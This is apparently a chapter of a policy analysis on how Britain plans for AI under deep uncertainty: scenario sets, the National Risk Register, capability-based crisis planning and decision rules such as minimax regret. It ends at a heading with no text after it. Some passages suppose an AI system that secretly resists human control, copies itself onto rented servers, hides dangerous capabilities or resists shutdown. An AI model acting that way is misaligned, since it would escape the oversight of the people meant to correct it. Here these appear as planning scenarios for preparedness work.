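If AI's effects are as hard to predict as Wise's results suggest, a government can describe several possible futures, rather than look for one correct forecast, and ask how well its plans would work in each. Or it can list the events it fears, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for the worst of them. Britain does both. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, writes scenarios for AI, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, keeps a register of national threats.

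### Building five futures for AI

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. Its authors started from six "critical uncertainties", factors they judged both influential and hard to predict:

- *Capability*: how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or beats people.
- *Distribution and access*: how many companies and countries build the best systems, and how easily everyone else can use them.
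- *Security*: whether AI stays under control, and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it.
- *Adoption*: how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- *Labour displacement*: whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them.
- *Global cooperation*: whether countries agree on standards or race each other.

Each uncertainty is scored from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome judged plausible for 2030 and 5 is the highest. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's.

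The office developed its method in 2023 for an earlier set of scenarios. It took five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Analysts discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set uses the same approach, but its six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five depends heavily on judgement.

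| Future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | The situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress has slowed, AI adds little to growth, and job losses stay within a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress has slowed, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
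| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI can do most remote work, firms replace their staff, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI beats experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control |

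The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different economies. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, firms use AI to produce more, and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and weaker consumer spending cancels almost all of the expected gain in growth. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 couldn't tell a finance ministry which economy to budget for.

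### Why the futures have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science treats estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of its report. It argues that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation can't resolve. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several of its five scenarios, or to move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. All five leave out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability would therefore apply to a future in which the government does nothing about AI until 2030, which hardly anyone expects.

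These are good reasons not to put a number on Slow Burn as a whole. They are weaker reasons not to put numbers on the three capability paths on which the five futures are based. By 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or sped up sharply, so the office could have asked its experts to give each path a probability, with the three adding up to 100%. The *International AI Safety Report* describes much the same paths and gives no probabilities either.

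Readers can still infer likelihoods from the scenarios, but in a less useful form. Progress slows in two of the five futures, continues in two and takes off in one, so a department that treats them all equally gives take-off a weight of 20% without discussing it. The office also expects the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete in that market, is unlikely, but it doesn't say how unlikely.

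### How the 2023 set aged

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, with a warning that parts might soon be out of date.

The Government Office for Science's 2026 edition cites METR's estimate that the longest software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. Chatbots had become agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheaply trained rival to Western models three months before the first set of scenarios appeared, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

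The office kept most of its framework but rewrote every narrative:

- "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new uses for existing models even if progress slowed.
- "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1.
- "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy. Its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because AI can't displace workers on that scale unless many firms use it.
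- "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" absorbed "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and became Take-Off, with a safety score of 1 instead of 4.
- Augmented Growth is new. The first set deliberately contained no largely favourable future, and the office wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities.

Only some of these changes respond to events. Mass displacement would have required wide adoption in 2023 too, so that revision corrects a weakness in the original scenario. The scores are hard to compare across editions, because even the slow futures now include AI that writes nearly all code. Open Frontier's lower score therefore doesn't mean the office expects weaker AI than it did in 2023. The new report also gives Slow Burn two access scores, 3 in the narrative and 2 in the comparison with the old set, so a one-point difference isn't very meaningful.

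"Progress continues" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which trend continues. The report's evidence annex mentions that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months requires doubling about every three months. Even at the slower rate, AI would progress from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones (about 167 working hours) by the spring of 2028. The continued-progress futures have AI completing tasks of "a month or longer" in 2030, so they may involve slower progress than their name suggests. But they also describe much more reliable AI, working on a wider range of tasks than METR measured, and the office warns that it did not simply extrapolate.

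### Whether the scenarios changed a decision

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword to the 2026 report that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. This is evidence that departments want scenarios. To show that the exercise had an effect, a department would need to publish its plans from before and after it and explain any differences.

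In the report's case study, officials at the Department of Health and Social Care chose three scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended them further into the future. They refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators, people in the AI sector and others. The case study doesn't name any policy that the department adopted, dropped or altered as a result.

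The department also made the test easier to pass by leaving out both futures in which progress slows and treating high AI capability as a given, which was in effect a forecast. A hospital plan that relied on AI to make up for a staff shortage could do well in all three remaining futures without anyone asking what would happen if the software came late.

Scenarios can produce advice without probabilities when the same action helps in every future. The Government Office for Science found three "low regret" areas in its first set of scenarios: reducing bias in AI models, improving AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. This advice is so broad that a minister could accept it without changing any policy. Harder choices, such as whether the benefits of open models outweigh the risk of misuse, depend on which future occurs, and the office left them open.

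### How the British risk register works

A risk register requires likelihoods. The UK government's internal register is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the public version is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

According to an extract from the NSRA's methodology, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, the department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the event. The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, using measures such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to transport. The Cabinet Office converts these estimates into scores, and groups of outside experts review the risks that affect the most areas. Officials then plot each risk on a grid. Risks in the red corner probably need their own plans, while many others can share generic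 plans for common consequences.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the current likelihood bands. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and scores 2 to 5 begin at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Impact scores also run from 1 to 5. The public register contains 95 risks.

People often describe this kind of ranking as likelihood times impact, but the British documents plot the two scores without multiplying them. That is sensible, because each likelihood band begins at about five times the probability of the one below, and multiplying scores on such a scale can reverse the order of two risks. Take a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5, and another with likelihood 3 and impact 2. Their products are 5 and 6, so the more likely risk looks slightly worse. Now suppose that their probabilities are 0.1% and 2.5%, and that each step in impact means ten times as much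 harm (an invented scale). If impact 1 is one unit of harm, the expected harms are

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 and 0.025 × 10 = 0.25

so the risk with the lower product is actually forty times worse.

### Which AI risks the rules leave out

A risk has to pass several tests before it reaches the grid. According to the methodology that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, there must be a credible possibility of the event within two years. In general, that means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, it is enough to show that someone has the intent and the capability and that Britain is vulnerable. (The document also writes the floor as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. It should be 0.001%.)

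*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two-year horizon and the floor exclude the kind of novel risk that advanced AI poses. Its point about the horizon is partly out of date. The UK government now assesses malicious risks over two years, because such threats can change quickly, and all other risks over five. Its 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered a five-year period for accidents, natural events and attacks. A five-year horizon still excludes a danger that experts expect in the late 2030s, even if preparing for it would take ten years.

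The floor is probably too low to exclude much. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the floor. But the risk may not be spread evenly, and most of it may lie beyond the horizon.

A more important rule in the methodology lets officials leave out a risk and keep it under review when there isn't enough evidence to assess it. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people can't stop it, fits that description. MI5, the domestic security service, mentioned it as a potential future threat in October 2025, but the House of Lords Library calls both its likelihood and its impact uncertain. The easier test for attacks may not help, because it depends on the intent of "potential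 perpetrators", and an AI system that picked up a harmful goal by accident in training isn't obviously a perpetrator. The NSRA also scores only single events, so it would have no score for an AI system failing in banks, hospitals and power stations at once, although officials do record which risks are linked.

The UK government covers gradual harms separately, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which has 26 entries. It classifies AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuous long-term challenge. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no, but pointed out that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already includes such scenarios.

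In July, the UK government kept AI classified as a chronic risk in its risk register. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI make sudden emergencies worse, so the register can cover AI that makes a familiar cyberattack faster or cheaper. The register still has no obvious place for an emergency that could happen only because of AI.

The entry rules are meant to keep the register short enough for emergency planners to act on. Keeping loss of control in a separate register does little harm if someone prepares for it there. But Mengesha and colleagues find that the government has not named a body to work out what capabilities it would need in an AI crisis involving several departments.

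### Influenza and COVID-19

A country can rank a danger first on its risk register and still be badly prepared for it. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, write that the preparations did not account for how much people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, and conclude that this made the response ineffective. That conclusion is too sweeping, since the response included mass vaccination, but a single property of a disease can determine whether a measure works.

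Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two diseases with which each infected person would infect three others, and that health officials immediately isolate everyone who has symptoms. If people without symptoms cause 10% of infections with the first disease, each case leads to only 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If they cause 50% of infections with the second, each case leads to 1.5 new ones and the epidemic keeps growing. Both diseases could still have the same likelihood and the same number of deaths in a reasonable worst case, which would put them in the same square on the grid.

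The NSRA's preference for representative scenarios makes it easier to miss such a difference. Under the methodology published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments should write generic scenarios where they can, and officials may leave out a risk whose impact resembles that of a more likely one. This works for needs that don't depend on the cause, such as extra hospital beds in a pandemic, but works badly for testing, isolation and border controls, which depend on how the disease spreads.

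The ranking correctly placed a pandemic among the greatest dangers Britain faced. More accurate probabilities would not have helped much if the plans still assumed the wrong disease.

Officials have since widened the range of scenarios. The Inquiry recommended a better approach to risk assessment, and the UK government (2025) has reported on its progress. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) now has scenarios for diseases that spread by several routes, including a novel coronavirus. The government plans for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, and puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. In the guide's worst case, half the population falls ill, but the guide doesn't specify how many infections would come from people without symptoms.

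A risk register with a single entry for "AI incident" could group together events that need different responses. A plan for responding to a foreign state that uses AI to attack the power grid would be of little use against a model that had copied itself onto rented servers, even if officials gave the two events the same scores.

### Planning around capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with the response to an event. For example, officials would ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented servers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would need to have the servers shut down. They can work on these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is. Defence planners have long used this method, called *capability-based planning*.

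The procedure starts with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-related biological threats and AI-related cyber threats. Each class has three axes with two values each, which gives eight possible combinations per class and 32 in all. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Declaring the axes in advance makes planners' biases easier to see. An American capability list from the 2000s was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

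A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its harm to third parties from 1 to 3. A government then picks a rule that turns the ratings into a ranking. The "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for harm.

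In a pilot that ranked 13 government capabilities, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries came top under most of the ranking rules. Twelve of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would fail if it lacked any one of 12 capabilities.

These results are very preliminary. The researchers rated 13 of the method's 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of recruiting a panel of experts. They call the ranking tentative. Each full set of ratings, covering all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, would take 1,820 assessments, and several people would have to rate each case to measure how far they agreed.

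Mengesha and colleagues are more hopeful about the ranking's stability. If most rules produce the same order, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But four of their five rules require an effectiveness score of at least 2, so some agreement is built in. The fifth requires a score of 3 and changes the order. Under that rule, the share of scenarios in which mobilising institutions qualifies falls to 4% (about one in 28), while the share for containing a deployed model is 32% (about nine in 28). A government that wants to coordinate would therefore choose different measures from one that wants to stop the crisis outright.

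### Ranking spending without probabilities

Even without probabilities, each scenario counts once, so a class with more scenarios has more influence on the result. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that adding explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they set out to avoid. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of axes, they kept the most severe one, and most of their library resembles Take-Off more than Slow Burn. A capability that is useful mainly in catastrophes will do better in such a library than in one that also includes minor incidents.

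Counting scenarios also can't settle how much to spend. Suppose an emergency system for shutting down data centres costs the same as a larger team for handling cyberattacks, and a government can afford only one. The shutdown system would prevent a loss of 100 in a loss-of-control crisis and do nothing otherwise. The team would prevent a loss of 5 in a major cyberattack. (These figures are invented too.) The shutdown system is the better purchase if a loss-of-control crisis is more than one-twentieth as likely as a major cyberattack. A set of scenarios without probabilities can't show whether that condition holds.

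Officials could use a risk register to compare loss of control with cyber risk if it listed both. If they leave out loss of control because they can't estimate it, the budget comes out as if they had put the chance at zero. The money then goes to the cyber team, even if nobody believes the chance is zero.

Officials could reduce the problem by entering a range where they can't defend a single likelihood band. If they put the likelihood of a major cyberattack at 20% and of loss of control at anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the break-even point of 1% falls inside the range. The minister still couldn't decide which to buy from the register alone, but the shutdown system would stay under consideration, and the register would show which expert disagreement matters for the decision.

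## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A minister whose advisers put the chance of a disaster anywhere from 0.1% to 5% still has to approve a budget. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing in that position, and only some of them need probabilities. People who agree on all the facts can choose different policies because they use different rules.

### Three decision rules

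Suppose a government is choosing between three policies for frontier AI. It could add no new rule. It could adopt a staged rule, which asks more of developers as their systems become more capable. Or it could require a strict licence for every advanced model. Its analysts consider three futures and score how much each policy would benefit the country in each one. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Slow change | Fast and benign | Fast and harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
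|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 90 |
| Staged rule | 8 | 40 | −30 | −30 | 20 |
| Strict licence | 2 | 15 | −10 | −10 | 35 |

Under *maximin*, the government picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which is the licence, at −10.

Under *minimax regret*, the government works out each policy's regret in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best policy there. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the harmful future the licence is best, and the regret is 20 for the staged rule and 90 for making no new rule. In the benign future making no new rule is best, and the regret is 10 for the staged rule and 35 for the licence. Making no new rule is also best if change is slow, when the regret is 2 for the staged rule and 8 for the licence. The government therefore picks the staged rule, whose largest regret is 20.

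*Expected value* is the average of a policy's payoffs, weighted by the probability of each future. Let *p* be the chance of the harmful future, and assume that the other two are equally likely. The expected values are

- no new rule: 30 − 130*p*
- staged rule: 24 − 54*p*
- strict licence: 8.5 − 18.5*p*

Making no new rule is best if *p* is below about 8%, the staged rule is best if it is between about 8% and 44%, and the licence is best if it is higher.

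The staged rule is the best choice for a wide range of beliefs about how likely the three futures are, although it is not the best policy in any one of them. A minister who asked experts for the most likely future and then chose the best policy for it would therefore never adopt the staged rule.

The minister also doesn't need a precise probability. An adviser who puts *p* at 10% and another who puts it at 40% should both recommend the staged rule. They might also disagree about the relative likelihood of the other two futures. If slow change is four times as likely as fast and benign change, the staged rule is best when *p* is between about 5% and 33%. If slow change is a quarter as likely, the range is 11% to 51%. Anyone who puts *p* between 11% and 33% can therefore choose the staged rule without settling that disagreement.

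The answer can be more sensitive to the payoffs. If developers could evade the staged rule so easily that its payoff in the harmful future fell from −30 to −60, its largest regret would rise to 50 and the licence would become the choice under minimax regret. The range of *p* in which the staged rule has the highest expected value would shrink to between about 13% and 24%. The government might learn more from finding out whether inspectors can catch evasion than from another survey about *p*.

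Maximin's obvious weakness is that it ignores everything except the worst case. If the licence scored −29 in the harmful future, a government using maximin would still choose it over the staged rule. It would gain one point in the harmful future but give up 25 in the benign one and 6 if change were slow.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

Charles Manski generally prefers minimax regret when planners can't defend a set of probabilities. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) explains that a policy with a small maximum regret produces a result close to the best achievable in every future the planner considers possible. Minimax regret also avoids the "extreme conservatism" that Manski (2026) attributes to maximin in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*.

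Minimax regret also has some political appeal. If three parties were each certain that a different one of the three futures would happen, none would expect to lose more than 20 points under the staged rule. The optimists would expect to lose 35 under the licence, and the pessimists would expect to lose 90 with no new rule. But minimax regret ignores how many people hold each view and how good their evidence is, so a tiny and badly informed party can determine the result.

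DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied the rule to climate policy in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They assumed that one of six climate models was correct and that the right discount rate was a whole number from 1% to 7%. A discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. They compared 43 policies: the best one for each of the 42 combinations of model and rate, and doing nothing. The policy with the smallest maximum regret was based on a relatively low discount rate, which favours cutting emissions quickly.

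That result uses no probabilities, but it depends on the range of discount rates. Distant damage counts for much more at 1% than at 7%, so the largest regrets probably come from the low end of the range. Someone who thinks 1% is absurd would object to including it, and the dispute would shift from probabilities to which rates to include.

Minimax regret can also favour *diversification*, or giving different people different treatments. Take two treatments, A and B, whose benefits add up person by person. Let M(A) be the most by which A could beat B in any possible future, and M(B) the most by which B could beat A. Manski shows that the planner minimises the maximum regret by giving B to a fraction

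M(B) / (M(A) + M(B))

of the population. A planner who uses expected value or maximin will usually give everyone the same treatment in this setting.

If the government in the example could choose only between no new rule and the licence, under the formula it would license 90 / (35 + 90) = 72% of developers. Its largest regret would be about 25, compared with 35 if it licensed all of them. But this assumes that the harm is proportional to the share of developers without a licence. A single unlicensed developer might cause a disaster, so licensing only some developers would be a poor safeguard.

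Diversification suits policies that mainly affect the people who receive them, such as retraining schemes for workers displaced by AI. If officials assign people to two schemes at random, they also learn which one works better and can assign more of the next group to it. Everyone has the same chance of getting the better scheme, but voters may object that some people end up in the worse one.

Regret also gives a different view of how much evidence a government should require before it acts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Chinese trial tested lopinavir and ritonavir together. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. Because the difference was not statistically significant, the researchers reported no benefit. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that, for a trial of this design, choosing whichever treatment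 did better would have a much smaller maximum regret than requiring a significant result.

The much larger British RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. That doesn't refute the calculation, since a rule that limits the size of mistakes doesn't prevent them all. But it shows the danger of treating a provisional choice as a finding. A government that adopts an AI safeguard on weak evidence should say that the evidence is weak and keep collecting more.

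### Options and futures that nobody listed

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that, under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the other options ranks best.

Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of national defences against AI. Its payoffs would be −20 if change is slow, 0 in the benign future and 10 in the harmful one. Its largest regret is 50, so the government rejects it. But the programme raises the best available payoff in the harmful future from −10 to 10, which raises the staged rule's largest regret from 20 to 40. The licence's largest regret stays at 35, because it comes from the benign future. Adding an option that the government rejects therefore changes its choice from the staged rule to the licence.

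Manski replies that a planner should aim to do well in the choice actually faced, and that consistency across imaginary menus isn't valuable in itself. When minimax regret gives a unique answer, no other policy does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that consistency conditions can't be judged without knowing the context.

This defence is reasonable for a planner working alone, but less reassuring in a government, where officials who want the licence could get it by adding the crash programme to the options paper. Expected value is safer here because a new option doesn't change how the existing ones compare. A ministry that uses minimax regret could protect itself by publishing its list of options early and checking whether removing any rejected option changes the result.

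All three rules also depend on which futures are listed. DeCanio and his colleagues listed six climate models, and there is no good reason to think any of them is exactly right. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, by Dominitz and Manski (2026), offers a partial remedy. Decision-makers give each future a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously they take it as a possibility, then multiply the regrets in that future by its weight. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so raising one doesn't require lowering another.

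In the AI example, if the slow and benign futures each have a weight of 1, the staged rule remains the best choice unless the weight on the harmful future falls below one-ninth. A sceptic could therefore take the harmful future much less seriously than the others and still accept the staged rule. But a minister might find it no easier to defend a weight of 0.1 over 0.2 than to defend a probability. Dominitz and Manski do not yet know whether real decision-makers will find the idea useful, and they plan to test this.

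### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, which changes the policy as well as helping to choose one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions under deep uncertainty, not better predictions. In outline, it works like this:

1. Officials and analysts agree on what they want to achieve, which policy to test first, which facts are uncertain and what result would count as failure.
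2. Analysts use a computer model to run the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, run it again and check how much the revision costs in futures where the original already worked.

The officials then decide whether the remaining failures are plausible enough to justify further spending. They may still need a rough probability, but only for the conditions in which the policy fails, such as a long drought combined with a fall in imported water. Estimating that is easier than having experts assign probabilities to every possible future at the start.

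In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported applying the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency wanted to know how well the plan would work under climate change. Lempert and Groves found that it could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, if climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and if less rain soaked into the groundwater basin.

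Allowing the agency to update the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes, and the best-performing revisions eliminated more than 80%. In one of these revisions, the agency would expand groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitor the balance between supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and stormwater capture if it saw shortages coming. These percentages are shares of simulated futures, and the reduction in the probability of high costs could be larger or smaller. The agency could still remove most of the failures it had found without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

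The same procedure would improve the staged rule in the AI example. The rule does worst in the harmful future, so the government might add a power to suspend dangerous systems quickly. If this raised the payoff in the harmful future from −30 to −15 and lowered it by one point in each of the others, the largest regret would fall from 20 to 11. The revised rule would have the highest expected value for any *p* from about 8% to 74%, compared with 8% to 44% before, so much of the disagreement about *p* would no longer affect the choice of policy.

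This approach is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a tested computer model of how a licensing rule would affect AI research, economic growth and the chance of an accident. Water planners, by contrast, know a good deal about how rain, reservoirs and demand interact. Ten thousand runs of a bad model could give a minister false confidence, because every run would contain the same mistakes.

Some AI strategies already aim for robustness. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win or slow an AI race. The aim makes sense, but someone still has to check whether each measure works across those courses. Resources spent preparing for one kind of disaster are not available for another.

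### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties contain a much simpler rule, the *precautionary principle*. Under its weak form, uncertainty about a serious harm is not a good enough reason to postpone preventing it. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an agreement among governments at a United Nations conference, applies this form to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and limits it to cost-effective measures. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want to introduce a risky technology must show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental advocates issued in 1998, is a well-known example.

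In the AI example, under the weak form, a minister can't reject the staged rule merely because nobody has proved that the harmful future will happen. The minister still has to compare costs to identify the best policy. The strong form comes closer to supporting the licence, or even a ban if no developer could prove its system safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong form gives no coherent guidance because precautions have risks too. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a drug to test its safety may leave patients to die without it. If a government has to avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve the drug nor delay it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers much more easily than others.

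His objection applies to the licence, which scores 35 points lower than no new rule in the benign future. Part of that gap could represent medicines that arrive years later. The people who would have lived longer if those medicines had arrived sooner are hard to identify, but they are as real as the victims of an AI accident.

One reply is to limit when the strong form applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) that maximin is reasonable if decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the level they can guarantee, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The futures on the list must also be realistic. Whether the example meets these conditions depends on what −30 represents. A government might reasonably risk a deep recession for a good chance of a much richer country, but if −30 means permanent dictatorship,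 choosing the licence looks far more sensible.

Another reply is to apply the principle to the precaution itself. Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, argues that the standard used to support a precaution must not also rule it out. If a possible catastrophe justifies the licence, then an equally plausible catastrophe caused by the licence would count against it. This avoids the contradiction Sunstein describes, but officials still have to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to count.

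Dominitz and Manski, building on work by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, give the principle a more precise meaning. Precaution makes sense when one option is well understood and the other is open to surprises that would mostly be bad. For example, if the government compares only the staged rule and the licence, and gives each listed future a weight of 1, it prefers the staged rule, because its largest regret is 20 and the licence's is 25. But suppose there is also an unlisted surprise that would leave the country up to 100 points worse off under the staged rule than under the licence, and never better off. The government should switch to the licence if it gives this surprise a weight of at least 0.25.

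That calculation assumes that surprises favour the stricter policy. This is plausible for greenhouse gases, where cutting emissions faster keeps the climate closer to conditions people know. It is less clear for AI, because strict licensing could also cause unexpected harm, such as leaving a few companies in control of the technology. Officials who invoke the precautionary principle should have to explain why they expect the unknown dangers to come mostly from the less strict policy.

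### Whether AI risk estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a democratic government owes an explanation to the people its rules burden, and that it can't give one if the case for a rule is an estimate nobody can justify.

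No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to provide a base rate. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and applying physics, but no comparable theory exists for losing control of AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, although participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

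Forecasters' track records don't settle disputes over probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to show with Brier scores that the rival was worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that produce them.

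Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* develops this into a case for *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover when something unexpected happens. Their proposals include reporting AI incidents, building technical expertise in government and strengthening defences that don't depend on controlling who has AI. Others support resilience for different reasons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for putting resilience and risk management at the core of a competitive national strategy.

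The criticism of the extinction estimates is strong, but it applies to low estimates too. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Spending nothing on prevention amounts to treating the chance as zero, as does leaving a danger off a risk register.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a serious argument about how governments should use power, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, partly because it could leave society dependent on a few companies. They may be right, but no past case shows how restrictions affect the risk of extinction from AI, so their claim has the same weakness as the estimates they reject.

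In the AI example, neither the staged rule nor the licence would help if the harmful future were impossible. On average, the staged rule would score 6 points lower than no new rule, and the licence 21.5 points lower. A resilience package might help even then. One that scored 11 if change is slow, 51 in the benign future and −70 in the harmful one would do better than no new rule in all three, so a government should prefer it whatever the probabilities are. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such policies should come first.

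But the package leaves a loss of 70 in the harmful future. The staged rule has a higher expected value than the package if *p* is above about 15%, and it still has the smallest maximum regret. A government could adopt both policies, but it would then have to ask whether the staged rule was worth its extra cost. If it tested policies only against the possibility that the risk is negligible, it would rule out the staged rule without answering that question. A fairer test would also include the possibility that the risk is high.

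The example's harmful future covers much more than extinction, so the tournament's percentages can't simply replace *p*. If it did mean extinction, a loss of 100 would be far too small. The staged rule costs 6 points on average when the harmful future doesn't happen, so it is better than no new rule if *p* is above

6 / (6 + loss prevented)

If the loss is 2,000 and the rule would certainly prevent it, the break-even probability is 0.3%, which is below the median estimates of both the AI experts and the superforecasters. An even larger loss would justify the rule at almost any probability, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor warn against such reasoning.

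If the rule had only a 1% chance of preventing the loss, the expected loss prevented would be 20 and the break-even probability would rise to 23%. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on whether it would work, and governments can investigate parts of this before anyone agrees on the chance of extinction. They can test whether inspectors detect dangerous capabilities that developers have deliberately hidden, and whether a company can stop a system that resists being shut down.

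## Acting now or waiting to learn

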